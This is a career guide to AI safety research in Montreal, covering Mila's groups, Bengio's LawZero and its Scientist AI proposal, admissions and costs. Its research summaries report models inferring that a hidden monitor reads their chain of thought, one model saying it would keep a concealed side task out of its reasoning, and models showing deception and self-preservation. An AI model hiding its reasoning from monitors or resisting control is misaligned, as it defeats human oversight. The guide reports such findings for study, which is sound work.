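# Montreal and Mila as a place for an academic career in AI safety

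## Mila, Bengio's turn to catastrophic risk, and who works on safety there

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded Mila, an artificial intelligence research institute in Montreal. Its members are professors at several Quebec universities and their students, who work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT and its rivals. In 2023 he began to warn publicly that this technology could lead to catastrophe, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Bengio is a large part of why someone who wants an academic career in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, would consider Montreal.

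Mila is not a university and grants no diplomas, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Every research student belongs to a partner institution, which handles admission, while Mila helps students find a supervisor. The partners include the Université de Montréal, McGill University, the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. Polytechnique and HEC professors also supervise students at other universities, so Mila's *Supervision Requests* page advises applicants to ask a prospective supervisor where to apply.

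Mila is a large, general machine learning institute in which some groups work on safety. Its *Impact Report 2024-2025* lists 197 faculty members, 42 of whom had joined within the year, and 1,222 student researchers as of October 2025, or about six students per professor. They had 657 projects under way and had published 725 peer-reviewed articles in a year. Hugo Larochelle, who became scientific director in 2025, told BetaKit in an interview for *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* that his priorities were keeping the research at a high level, helping professors and students commercialize it, and supporting startups. The two professors at Mila best known for work on catastrophic risk are Bengio and David Krueger. Both hold posts in the Université de Montréal's Department of Computer Science and Operations Research (DIRO) and are core academic members, Mila's name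 for the professors most closely attached to it.

### Safety research before 2023

Krueger first came to Montreal as a student because he was worried about superintelligent AI, which was unusual at the time. In 2012 he had followed Hinton's online lectures on deep learning and concluded that the approach might, within a few decades, produce AI much smarter than people at everything. He later told Canadian members of Parliament that he already feared such a system could cause human extinction, and that he went to study under Bengio hoping to learn that the experts had good reasons not to worry. Instead, he found that nobody was really thinking about it. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Krueger is a committed advocate speaking from memory, but Bengio's own account of those years is consistent with his.

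Krueger kept raising it. During graduate school, which he finished in 2021, he also helped 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, bring newcomers into AI safety.

In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, granted Mila $2.4 million over four years for research on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio, Mila's founder, led the project. By one account he had dismissed the issue in conversation about three years earlier, and people in the safety community saw the grant as a large change of mind. Mila therefore had safety funding, and at least one student who talked about little besides safety, well before the later change of mind that made Bengio famous outside computer science.

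### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter in the AI newsletter Transformer, that for a long time he continued his research and played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that the risks, if real, were remote, and that somebody else would find the fixes in time.

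The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 ended that. Bengio saw that the field was much closer than he had assumed to capable systems that nobody knows how to control, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the danger. He says he could not leave the matter to chance because of his children and grandchildren. He gave this account in retrospect, in a letter meant to persuade others to make a similar break. Perhaps most tellingly, years of arguments from colleagues and a foundation's funding for the research had not changed his mind before ChatGPT did.

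On March 29, 2023, Bengio signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, it called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The companies did not pause. That same year Krueger, by then teaching at Cambridge, initiated a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with hundreds of other researchers.

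Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm may follow and how well the safeguards work. More than 100 experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, contributed to the 2026 edition. Before its launch, Bengio said in Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some leading models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is the ability to work out their own circumstances, such as that they are being tested.

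In 2025 Bengio moved from scientific director of Mila to an advisory role. Laurent Charlin of HEC Montréal became interim scientific director in May, and Larochelle, who had headed the Google Brain laboratory in Montreal, later succeeded him, BetaKit reported. In June, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He is still a full professor and can supervise students, but they now share his time with LawZero, where he is co-president and scientific director, an international report, and a good deal of diplomacy.

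### The appeal of October 2026

Bengio's open letter, dated October 8, 2026, is addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asks those of them who work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to leave if safety is truly their priority. The letter is one of the strongest statements of the case for working elsewhere.

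Bengio writes that the safety teams' work does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect help from the companies' leaders either. The week before, he had briefed the United Nations Security Council on recent incidents in which companies lost control of AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches there that he found very similar to his own. Yet in his view the companies have given safety research a lower priority and have kept moving towards AI that improves itself. He grants that shareholders, profits and rivalry constrain the chief executives. He rejects the usual justifications for racing: that China must not get there first, and that each American company is the only one that would use the technology morally. He does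 not think sufficient regulation will arrive in time either, which leaves the choice with individual employees.

He concedes that there are reasons to stay at a company, above all that staff have "vastly more information and resources than the public" with which to do good, and he says that he is not passing judgment on them. This matters a great deal for an academic, because a researcher inside a company can study a model while it is in training and try out changes to how the company trains it, whereas a PhD student in Montreal mostly has access only to the finished model.

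Bengio is also recruiting, so he is not a neutral adviser on where to work, though he may still be right about the companies. In the same letter, he offers LawZero as an alternative that answers to no shareholders and is short of time and people.

Several people had reached a similar view before Bengio wrote. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Bengio quotes his description, in *Time*, of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and kept their heads down. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff members who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. People can evidently share Bengio's fear and keep their jobs, which cuts against his conclusion. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks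 earlier for METR, an independent organization that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. METR is neither a frontier model company nor a university, so researchers have more options than Bengio's letter suggests.

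No company seems to have answered Bengio directly. The closest replies are arguments that people made before the letter or about LawZero. In a discussion under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a post on the LessWrong forum, one AI company employee put the odds of catastrophe low, given how humanity will respond. The employee opposed a pause or a ban but thought that OpenAI employees should feel free to speak up for one. Anyone who thinks the odds are low has little reason to resign. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that some critics think LawZero's approach would be less solid in practice than on paper. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems advance so fast and cost so much to match. If they are right, a safety researcher who moves to LawZero gives up some influence over the systems that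 people use.

Knowing how often safety staff have changed what a company did, and who replaces those who leave, would do most to settle the dispute, but outsiders can see little of either. If the replacement cares less about safety, leaving has a downside. Someone choosing where to do a PhD does not face this problem yet, because starting a degree does not vacate a safety job, and a degree from Montreal does not rule out working at a company or METR afterwards.

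### Groups that work on catastrophic risk

Bengio's own group is small. In November 2026, Mila's profile of him listed eight PhD students, four postdocs (researchers on fixed-term contracts after the PhD) and no master's students. Four of the PhD students and one of the postdocs had another professor as their main supervisor. Bengio was therefore the main supervisor of four PhD students, at an institute with more than 1,200 student researchers.

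Judging by the papers, they don't all work on safety either. Of the first twelve papers on the profile, four are about AI safety. Two are about chemistry, one on catalysts for producing hydrogen and the other on designing molecules that a laboratory can actually make. Most of the others propose or test general machine learning methods.

*Noticing the Watcher* is a good example of the safety work. Many language models write out their reasoning, their "chain of thought", before they act, and a developer can have a second system check it for signs of bad intent. This works best if the model does not know its reasoning is being read. The researchers gave models a main task and a concealed side task over several episodes and told them that their reasoning was private. A hidden monitor read the reasoning and blocked any episode in which it looked suspicious. Although the blocking was the only clue,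 the most capable models became confident in up to 19% of episodes that someone was observing their thinking. In rare cases, a model then said it would keep the side task out of its reasoning, but every model that did so failed and discussed the side task openly in the next episode. This result is reassuring about the models tested but less so about later ones, because the awareness grew with capability.

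Another of the four papers, *CIAware-Bench*, addresses a related problem, whether a model can tell that its work has been altered. In AI control, a line of research that assumes a model may be working against its users, a trusted model can rewrite an untrusted model's risky actions. The researchers tested whether eleven frontier models could detect such changes in essay writing and three sets of coding and computer tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the best result was 0.87, but most models did much worse. Detection was generally easier when the two models came from different families, probably because each developer's models have a recognizable style. Both papers needed access to leading models but not to how companies train them, which shows that a university group can do useful work of this kind despite the handicap Bengio concedes.

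A third paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, sets out a mathematical argument for Scientist AI, the system LawZero plans to build. Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill, is one of Bengio's coauthors on it.

The group's safety work overlaps with its other research more than the paper titles suggest. Scientist AI is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, P(statement | data), the probability that a statement is true given all the evidence. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, one of the general papers, also deals with a Bayesian posterior, but in a simpler setting. Given a few noisy measurements, the method draws candidate equations in proportion to their posterior probability instead of choosing a single best one. A student could spend years on this problem and learn much of what Scientist AI requires, but never work on safety itself,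 so applicants should ask which project a place comes with. They should also ask Bengio's office whether he will take anyone new that year and, if not, which colleague might be principal supervisor.

Krueger's group is smaller still and is currently closed. He returned to Montreal as an assistant professor in 2024. His Mila profile, *David Scott Krueger*, describes work on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through technical research, education, governance and advocacy. His technical research covers how systems learn, how they come to pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and how they manipulate people. One paper on his profile, *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, concerns hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a network so that a particular input triggers a specific wrong output. Krueger and his coauthors built a second network to detect these backdoors using only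 the first network's weights, the internal numbers it learns in training. They trained the detector on about 4,000 image classifiers, some with backdoors and some without. Those classifiers are much smaller than a modern language model, so the result is a proof of principle. The foundation Schmidt Sciences also lists him, with Mila as his institution, in its program on the science of trustworthy AI, on its page *David Krueger*.

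In December 2025 Krueger's Mila profile showed a single PhD student, whose principal supervisor was someone else. He is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not accepting new students. He is the founding chief executive of Evitable (biographical note to Krueger, 2026, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. According to its appeal for donations, Evitable planned to spend the first half of 2026 on media work and coalitions, and the second half on making AI an issue in the American midterm elections. It was hiring for communications, operations and a chief of staff, none of them research posts. Idealist's *Evitable* gives its location as Berkeley, California. Evitable therefore offers little to someone looking for safety research in Montreal.

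Krueger's reasons for the campaign also matter to students considering him as a supervisor. He told Parliament that none of the usual technical approaches is adequate, naming interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), testing and alignment. He said tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. In *AI is not inevitable*, where he announced Evitable, he calls the barriers to stopping AI development political rather than technical. Some students will want a supervisor with these views, but those who hope to solve the technical problem should know that he doubts it can be done in time. He is on leave for 2026, so anyone who hopes to start with him in 2027 should ask whether he will be back and have room.

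### Groups that work on present harms

Other people at Mila study the harm that AI causes now or will cause soon. AJung Moon, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill and a core academic member of Mila, leads a laboratory on responsible AI and robotics called RAISE. Makers of AI-powered robots lack the kind of accepted methods that aircraft and car makers have for checking the safety of a whole system before anyone uses it. Moon's group adapts the practices of safety engineering to fill that gap, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, and works with researchers and companies to identify and reduce possible harms. Moon also helped to shape TRAIL, Mila's training program in trustworthy and responsible AI. Moon's CIFAR chair brings long-term federal money for research and for training new researchers,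 which is a good sign for prospective students but doesn't guarantee them a place.

Mila itself runs an AI Safety Studio, which works on the harms chatbots do to their users today, not on loss of control over AI. Its name can mislead a newcomer who has read Bengio's letters and expects "safety" to mean the latter.

People can also enter the field through law and policy. According to the full Mila *2024-25 Impact Report*, Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, became a co-chair at the federal government's Canadian AI Safety Institute.

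Others among the 197 faculty members almost certainly do work that would suit a safety student, though some may not call it safety. People who describe their field as responsible or trustworthy AI can also write papers on robustness, monitoring agents or evaluating a system before release. A supervisor's last two years of papers are a better guide than the group's label, and so is asking directly which project has money for a student.

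## LawZero: its research, money and jobs

LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026, about three times as many people as Bengio's group at the university. Its research centers on a single project, Scientist AI. Anyone who comes to Montreal because of Bengio will eventually have to decide what they think of that project, so it helps to understand it before looking at the jobs.

### From a project at Mila to a nonprofit

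Work on the idea behind LawZero began in spring 2024, a year after Bengio started to warn about catastrophic risk, and Mila incubated the organization. In February 2025 Bengio and twelve coauthors published the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. LawZero launched that June and has its offices in Mila's building, in the Mile-Ex district. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), LawZero said it started because of evidence that the leading models were developing dangerous behavior, including deception and self-preservation.

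LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that neither the market nor governments can pressure it in ways that compromise safety. It has no shareholders waiting for a product, so the claim about the market is easy to believe. The claim about governments became harder to believe in September 2026, when Canada and Germany announced several times more money for it than its donors had given.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

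*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger of current AI to goals that developers didn't deliberately give it. A language model first learns to imitate text written by people, and can pick up human goals such as staying alive. Developers then reward it for answers that human raters like, which favors answers that influence the raters. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both problems by separating prediction from action. Its central component is a predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely one statement is to be true, given another.

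Training starts with rewriting the data. If a forum user posts that a bridge is closed, an ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. LawZero would instead store the post as "a user wrote on Tuesday that the bridge is closed", which is true whether or not the bridge is closed. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of calculations would be stored as plain facts. A story in which a robot begs people not to switch it off would become a record that somebody wrote such a story, which the predictor is trained to explain rather than imitate. Bengio and colleagues specify what this rewriting must achieve but offer no finished algorithm for it, which is a big gap because everything later in the design depends on it.

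The predictor then learns to explain the records. When a record contains a claim, the system must also evaluate whether the claim is true. If fifty people write that a bridge is closed and the traffic sensors show no cars, a closed bridge explains all of this, whereas fifty unrelated lies and broken sensors would be a more complicated explanation. A second model, the explainer, suggests hidden facts such as the bridge being closed. The predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system can average over several sets of suggestions to improve its answer. It can also display the suggestions so that people can check the reasoning.

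The training target is the Bayesian posterior, a probability that depends on starting assumptions as well as the data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers approximate this probability and do not depend on the answers' consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin, the starting assumptions are bad or the computing power is insufficient.

Developers must therefore never reward the predictor for what happens after somebody reads its answer. They train it on a fixed set of data and may not choose between saved versions by comparing their results in use. They can later add those results, as ordinary records, to the data for a new training run. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

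The paper expresses this precisely as a symmetry and gives a toy example. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast shifts the odds. The symmetry requires the push at any number to be the exact opposite of the push at its negative, so a predictor that pushes up at 3 must push down at −3. It therefore cannot steer the number to 5, which would require pushing up from everywhere below 5 and down from everywhere above. However, a predictor that steers the number towards zero satisfies the condition, so the symmetry does not rule out all steering. Bengio and colleagues also require the symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

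The last part is the guardrail, which uses the predictor's estimates to control the system's output. People must first define the harmful event they want to avoid. The guardrail then compares how likely that event is if the system acts and if it does not.

In an invented example, an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes installing an update, and the harmful event is a leak of patient records. The predictor puts the chance of a leak at 0.1% if the agent does nothing and 2% if it installs the update. The odds therefore rise from 1 to 999 to 1 to 49, about a twentyfold increase. The guardrail takes the natural logarithm of that increase, which is about 3.0. If the hospital has set the threshold at 1, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 2.7, the guardrail blocks the update. An update that raised the chance only to 0.2% would score about 0.7 and be allowed.

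The comparison with doing nothing is useful because a simpler rule that blocked anything with more than a 5% chance of harm would have allowed the first update. But it assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the update fixes a security hole, leaving it out is dangerous too, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. Risk can also build up over several updates that the guardrail allows. Ten updates that each doubled the odds of a leak would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 50%. The paper therefore also has to assume that a guardrail with perfectly honest estimates would keep the total risk acceptable over the whole period of use.

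### What the paper proves

The main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a predictor that underestimates harm consistently enough for the guardrail to let a disaster through. This is a narrower question than whether Scientist AI is safe.

Imagine all the predictors that could come out of a random starting point, sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the honest ones. Call the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band R. Training might make dangerous predictors more common within a band, and C is the most by which it can multiply their share. The theorem is that, at every step of training,

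chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

As an example with invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Its significance depends on whether C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They argue that R is small because a disaster would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail on a mental health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users, or 10,000 messages in all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and their theorem rightly does not assume independence, since errors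 in neural networks tend to occur together. A single blind spot for slow manipulation could cause thousands of those misjudgments.

The argument that C is small rests on the training rule. Training does not reward harmful consequences, so it could favor dangerous predictors only if they happened to have some feature that it does reward. This is plausible, but the paper contains no measurement of it.

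Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The argument also requires that nobody has manipulated the data or the starting assumptions. It defines danger by what the data support, so even an honest predictor could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The paper also does not fully solve the problem of a network that encodes beliefs it cannot express in words, which people reading its explanations would miss.

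Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantees cover only goals that arise inside the predictor and "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". A company could write a program that uses the predictor to find which of a thousand actions would most increase the company's profits, then carries out that action. The whole system would then have a goal even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such systems, deliberate misuse and interactions between several predictors to future work. The omission of agentic systems matters because most companies want to sell agents.

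### Will it hold up, and will it come in time?

The critics whom Wiblin described on the 80,000 Hours podcast doubt that the guarantees would hold in a real system. Bengio and his coauthors accept much of this. They leave it to engineers to test their assumptions about how the predictor will understand language, and they suggest some tests. One is to ask a model whether a claim is true and, separately, whether someone would say it, and check that it distinguishes the two. Another is to rephrase or translate a question and check that the probability stays the same. A PhD student could do either with an openly available model. It is much harder to test whether a small share of dangerous predictors stays small in a network of commercial size, and on this point the critics have the stronger argument for now.

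Their other objection is that Scientist AI will come too late. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor needs no new kind of hardware, and that in principle it could use the same architectures, data and computing power as a language model and predict text just as well. LawZero also plans to build on existing work. Its advertisement for a *Senior ML Research Scientist* lists adapting existing frontier models among the duties. A guardrail could also be useful around another company's agent before LawZero has completed its own system.

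These answers are reasonable, but they leave out the companies that run the agents. A guardrail protects people only if the company installs it and accepts the delays and refusals it causes. The guardrail must also analyze the agent's plans well enough to predict the harm, which gets harder as agents improve. LawZero writes in another job advertisement, *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research*, that frontier AI companies are spending billions of dollars on existing methods. LawZero's budget is far smaller, though it has grown quickly.

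### Money

LawZero launched with about US$30 million from donors. Some reports put the figure at $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. In August 2025 LawZero announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). It did not disclose the amount, but its total funding was then more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

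In February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. On September 16, 2026, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, Canada and Germany announced joint funding for LawZero of up to C$300 million, about seven times its launch funding.

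The $300 million is a ceiling, and LawZero could receive less. LawZero's announcement (2026) and Fortin (2026), *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu'à 300 M$ sur l'IA de Yoshua Bengio*, both say "up to" $300 million, but BetaKit left out "up to" and wrote that LawZero had secured $300 million. Fortin gives neither the conditions nor the split between the two governments. The only hint about Canada's share is weak. *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, The Gentle Light's summary of press reports from before the announcement, cites a source who put the sum under discussion with Ottawa at more than $100 million. Anyone with an offer from LawZero has reason to ask how much of the money is firm and how many years it covers.

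LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and computing power. Two Canadian data center companies, Hypertec and 5C, will provide part of the computing power in Canada. Computing power could matter as much to a researcher as salary, because experiments on large models require it. The governments also have their own aims. Solomon presented the investment as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different goal from preventing catastrophe, although one project might do both.

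### Jobs and internships

In July 2026 LawZero wanted to grow from roughly 40 people to 100 within a year. Its job advertisements from May to August suggest that most of its researchers will have a doctorate or several years in industry. Some of these jobs may no longer be open.

LawZero's mathematical scientist job is the closest to academic research. It requires a PhD in machine learning, mathematics, statistics or a related field. The mathematical scientist writes papers and works with Bengio on the theory of Scientist AI, including proofs that hold with limited data and computing power. LawZero considers willingness to travel to conferences with Bengio a big plus. The machine learning manager job also requires a PhD, plus at least ten years in machine learning and five years leading people.

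LawZero does not always require a doctorate. Its *ML Developer (Applied Research)* posting calls for a master's degree or equivalent work experience, and at least three years in industry. The developer would apply Scientist AI to practical problems, while the senior research scientist designs new models and the experiments to test them. In August LawZero was also looking for someone to build an evaluation team separate from its main research, so that outsiders could trust its claims about capability and safety (LawZero's *Director of Evaluations*). This may be one of the most useful jobs there, because so much of the safety argument still needs testing.

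Students can join LawZero through internships. Its *ML Developer Intern* posting describes work on data sets, software tools and experiments, alongside research scientists and the people responsible for products. This is applied engineering, so it may not suit a student who wants to prove theorems with Bengio. LawZero cannot award degrees, so a PhD student who wants to work on Scientist AI still needs a university and a professor.

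In August, the startup directory Clera showed five LawZero listings for three jobs, in data processing, science communication and office administration, because two of the jobs were listed in both French and English. That is few for an organization that wants to hire 60 people in a year, but Clera's list did not include the evaluation job and came before the September announcement. LawZero's careers page is the place to look for newer openings.

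The mathematical scientist and the manager both get health insurance, 20 days of vacation in the first year, and an employer retirement contribution of 4% of salary, even if they contribute nothing themselves. LawZero adds another 8% of salary for retirement savings or bonuses. Neither advertisement gives the salary, so applicants have to ask for it before they can compare the offer with a postdoc or a company job.

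### Between LawZero and Mila

LawZero and Mila share a building and also have people in common. Valérie Pisano, Mila's president and chief executive, sits on LawZero's board, and according to BetaKit many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila. The 2026 paper has 16 authors, ten of whom give LawZero as an affiliation. Three of those ten, Bengio, Oliver Richardson and Damiano Fornasiere, also list Mila. Of the other six, four are from Arb Research, a research consultancy, one is from Berkeley and one is from Oxford. Mila and LawZero are both among the paper's supporters.

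This closeness is mostly an advantage for a student. Someone at Mila can meet LawZero's staff, learn what they need and perhaps write a paper with them before applying for a job. But if a supervisor works for both Mila and LawZero, the student should settle early on who chooses the project, who owns the code and whether LawZero can delay publication.

Compared with an academic, a LawZero employee mainly gives up the freedom to change research topic. LawZero asks its machine learning manager for "strong alignment" with the existing research agenda and recommends reading about Scientist AI before applying. The mathematical scientist is free to scrutinize that agenda and help shape it, but someone who came to believe the whole approach was mistaken would have a problem. A professor could drop the topic and keep the post, and a PhD student could often move to another project or supervisor. A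 job at LawZero also doesn't lead to a degree or let employees supervise degree students of their own. These drawbacks matter less to someone who already has a PhD and is convinced by Scientist AI, because they would get Bengio's attention, colleagues working on the same problem and, if the government money arrives, more computing power than most university groups have.

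## How students and postdocs get in

A research student at Mila must be accepted by both a professor and the university where that professor teaches. Mila's supervision request form, which helps applicants get a professor's acceptance, is open from October 15 to December 1 each year. The window for fall 2027 closed on December 1, 2026, so most people who begin planning now will start in fall 2028.

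### Choosing professors and sending the request

Applicants apply through Mila's online portal, MyMila, and may name up to three senior professors from any of the partner universities. They can also express interest in Mila's associate academic members, and professors they did not name may contact them. A student's access to Mila's resources depends on the supervisor's status there, which is worth asking about before accepting an offer. In 2023 Mila told applicants that their first choice took priority over their second. This is no longer in the instructions, but it still makes sense to put the best fit first.

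Some professors accept students only through the request. Mila's *MSc research* lists it as a required first step for anyone who wants a supervisor at DIRO, Bengio and Krueger's department. McGill NLP, a language research lab, also requires it, along with an application to McGill. Other professors don't use it, and Mila tells applicants to email them directly. A professor's website usually explains how to apply. Gauthier Gidel, for example, hires a few students each year and asks applicants in *Prospective Students* to put a set tag in the subject line of their emails.

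Each professor has few places for new students. A PhD takes four to five years on average, according to Mila's *PhD research*, so Bengio, who has four PhD students, would have room for about one new student a year if his group stayed the same size. The McGill School of Computer Science has 60 PhD students, which works out to 12 to 15 new ones a year across all areas of computer science.

PhD applicants to the Université de Montréal hear at the end of January whether they have an interview. They talk to a professor by video in February, and unsuccessful applicants find out in March, according to Mila's *Université de Montréal Ph.D*. Other professors may not answer until April.

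### Applying to the university

University deadlines can fall before a professor at Mila has answered. McGill University's *Computer Science (PhD)* gives the deadlines for a fall start as December 15 for foreign applicants and February 15 for Canadians and permanent residents. Foreign applicants therefore have to apply and pay the fee before they know whether anyone at Mila wants to supervise them.

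DIRO's fall deadline was February 1 as of 2024, according to the Université de Montréal's *Admission procedure to the Department of Computer Sc. and Operational Research*. The department considers a PhD application only if one of its professors has agreed to supervise the student and has the money for the whole degree. The February 1 deadline falls before most of Mila's interviews, so applicants should ask DIRO how it treats people who come through Mila. Mila advises them to prepare the university application at the same time as their request to Mila.

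McGill's *School of Computer Science Graduate Applications and Admissions FAQ* says the PhD form asks for at least three proposed supervisors, whereas Mila's form allows at most three. McGill also expects applicants to have a master's degree with a grade average of at least 3.2 out of 4. It expects those who did not study in English to score 100 on the TOEFL English test or 6.5 on the IELTS.

Students with a bachelor's degree normally do a two-year research master's before a PhD, which may surprise Americans. Mila and McGill make exceptions for outstanding applicants, and McGill's School of Computer Science lets strong master's students move to the PhD after one year without finishing the master's.

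Some people who missed Mila's window may still be able to start in fall 2027. As of early December 2026, McGill's deadlines for that intake had not passed, and professors who don't use the request can still take students. McGill also admits PhD students for the winter term, with an August 1 deadline for foreign applicants.

### A calendar for fall 2028

The table is for a foreign student with a master's degree who wants to start a PhD in September 2028 and would be happy at either university. Mila and McGill say that some of their dates are the same every year. Dates marked with an asterisk assume that 2027–28 will follow the pattern of earlier years. The first row is based on Mila's *Virtual Information Sessions*, which ran from August to October in 2026.

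| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August to October 2027* | Attend Mila's online information sessions and read professors' recent papers |
| September 15, 2027 | McGill opens its applications |
| October 15 to December 1, 2027 | Send the supervision request |
| December 15, 2027 | Finish the McGill application, which also counts as the application for funding |
| Late January 2028* | Hear about interviews for the Université de Montréal |
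| Before February 1, 2028* | Apply to DIRO |
| February 2028* | Interviews |
| By April 2028 | Hear from the last professors |
| On receiving the admission letter | Apply for Quebec's approval and the study permit |
| September 2028* | Start |

McGill warns that it can change its deadlines without notice.

### Stipends, tuition and rent

Master's students usually receive a stipend from their supervisor's research funds, and Mila tells them to ask the supervisor for the amount. PhD students have reason to ask too, because the official figures are a poor guide to what they will receive. As of 2024, DIRO guaranteed its full-time PhD students $12,000 a year (all amounts are in Canadian dollars) until they passed the comprehensive examination and $15,000 a year after that, for four years in total. The Université de Montréal's *Financial assistance* explains that the department subtracts from this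 guarantee whatever the student gets from the supervisor, scholarships and teaching. The guarantee is therefore a minimum, and it is too little to live on by itself.

McGill's computer science school funds all its PhD students, but the amount varies by student and appears only in the admission letter. In McGill's mathematics department, foreign PhD students received $33,250 in 2025–26 and Canadians $18,000, according to McGill University's *2025-2026 Funding Chart and Fees*. But after the tuition and fees listed there, foreign students had about $11,500 left and Canadians about $12,500. At HEC Montréal, another of Mila's partners, the PhD in financial engineering pays at least $30,000 a year for four years, according to HEC Montréal's *Tuition fees and Funding*.

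Tuition depends heavily on citizenship. In 2026–27 Canadian PhD students at McGill pay $1,558.80 a term, or about $3,100 for fall and winter. Foreign students pay a supplement of $8,022.60 a term, which brings their total for the year to about $19,200, according to McGill University's *Tuition & Fees 2026-27*. Students who arrive with a master's degree pay the full rate for the first three years and much less per term after that.

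McGill's faculties can nominate PhD students in their first three years for a waiver of the supplement, but students cannot apply themselves, according to the university's *Differential Fee Waivers (DFWs) for International Students*. French citizens can get an exemption under an agreement between France and Quebec. The Université de Montréal appears to be more generous. After School Africa's *The Université de Montréal is offering an exemption scholarship for international students* reports that the university automatically waives the whole supplement for foreign PhD students, worth $7,789.05 a term, and Mastersportal lists the same yearly amount. The waiver could easily matter more than a difference in stipend, but both sources are scholarship directories, so applicants should have the university confirm it in writing.

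The budget below is for a foreign student's first year. The living allowance is the $24,186 that one McGill department set for its PhD students in 2025–26, and the fees and insurance also come from McGill's figures for that department. Rent, taken out of the allowance, is assumed to be $900 a month for a room in a shared apartment. Every extra $100 in monthly rent adds $1,200 to the total. Tuition for the Université de Montréal assumes Quebec's basic rate for 45 credits, the number the directories use for the yearly waiver.

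| | McGill, no waiver | McGill, with waiver | Université de Montréal, with waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition | $19,200 | $3,100 | $4,700 |
| Fees and insurance | $3,300 | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| Rent | $10,800 | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| Food, transport and everything else | $13,400 | $13,400 | $13,400 |
| Total | $46,700 | $30,600 | $32,200 |

A stipend of $30,000 would almost cover the year at McGill with a waiver, but would leave the student nearly $17,000 short without one.

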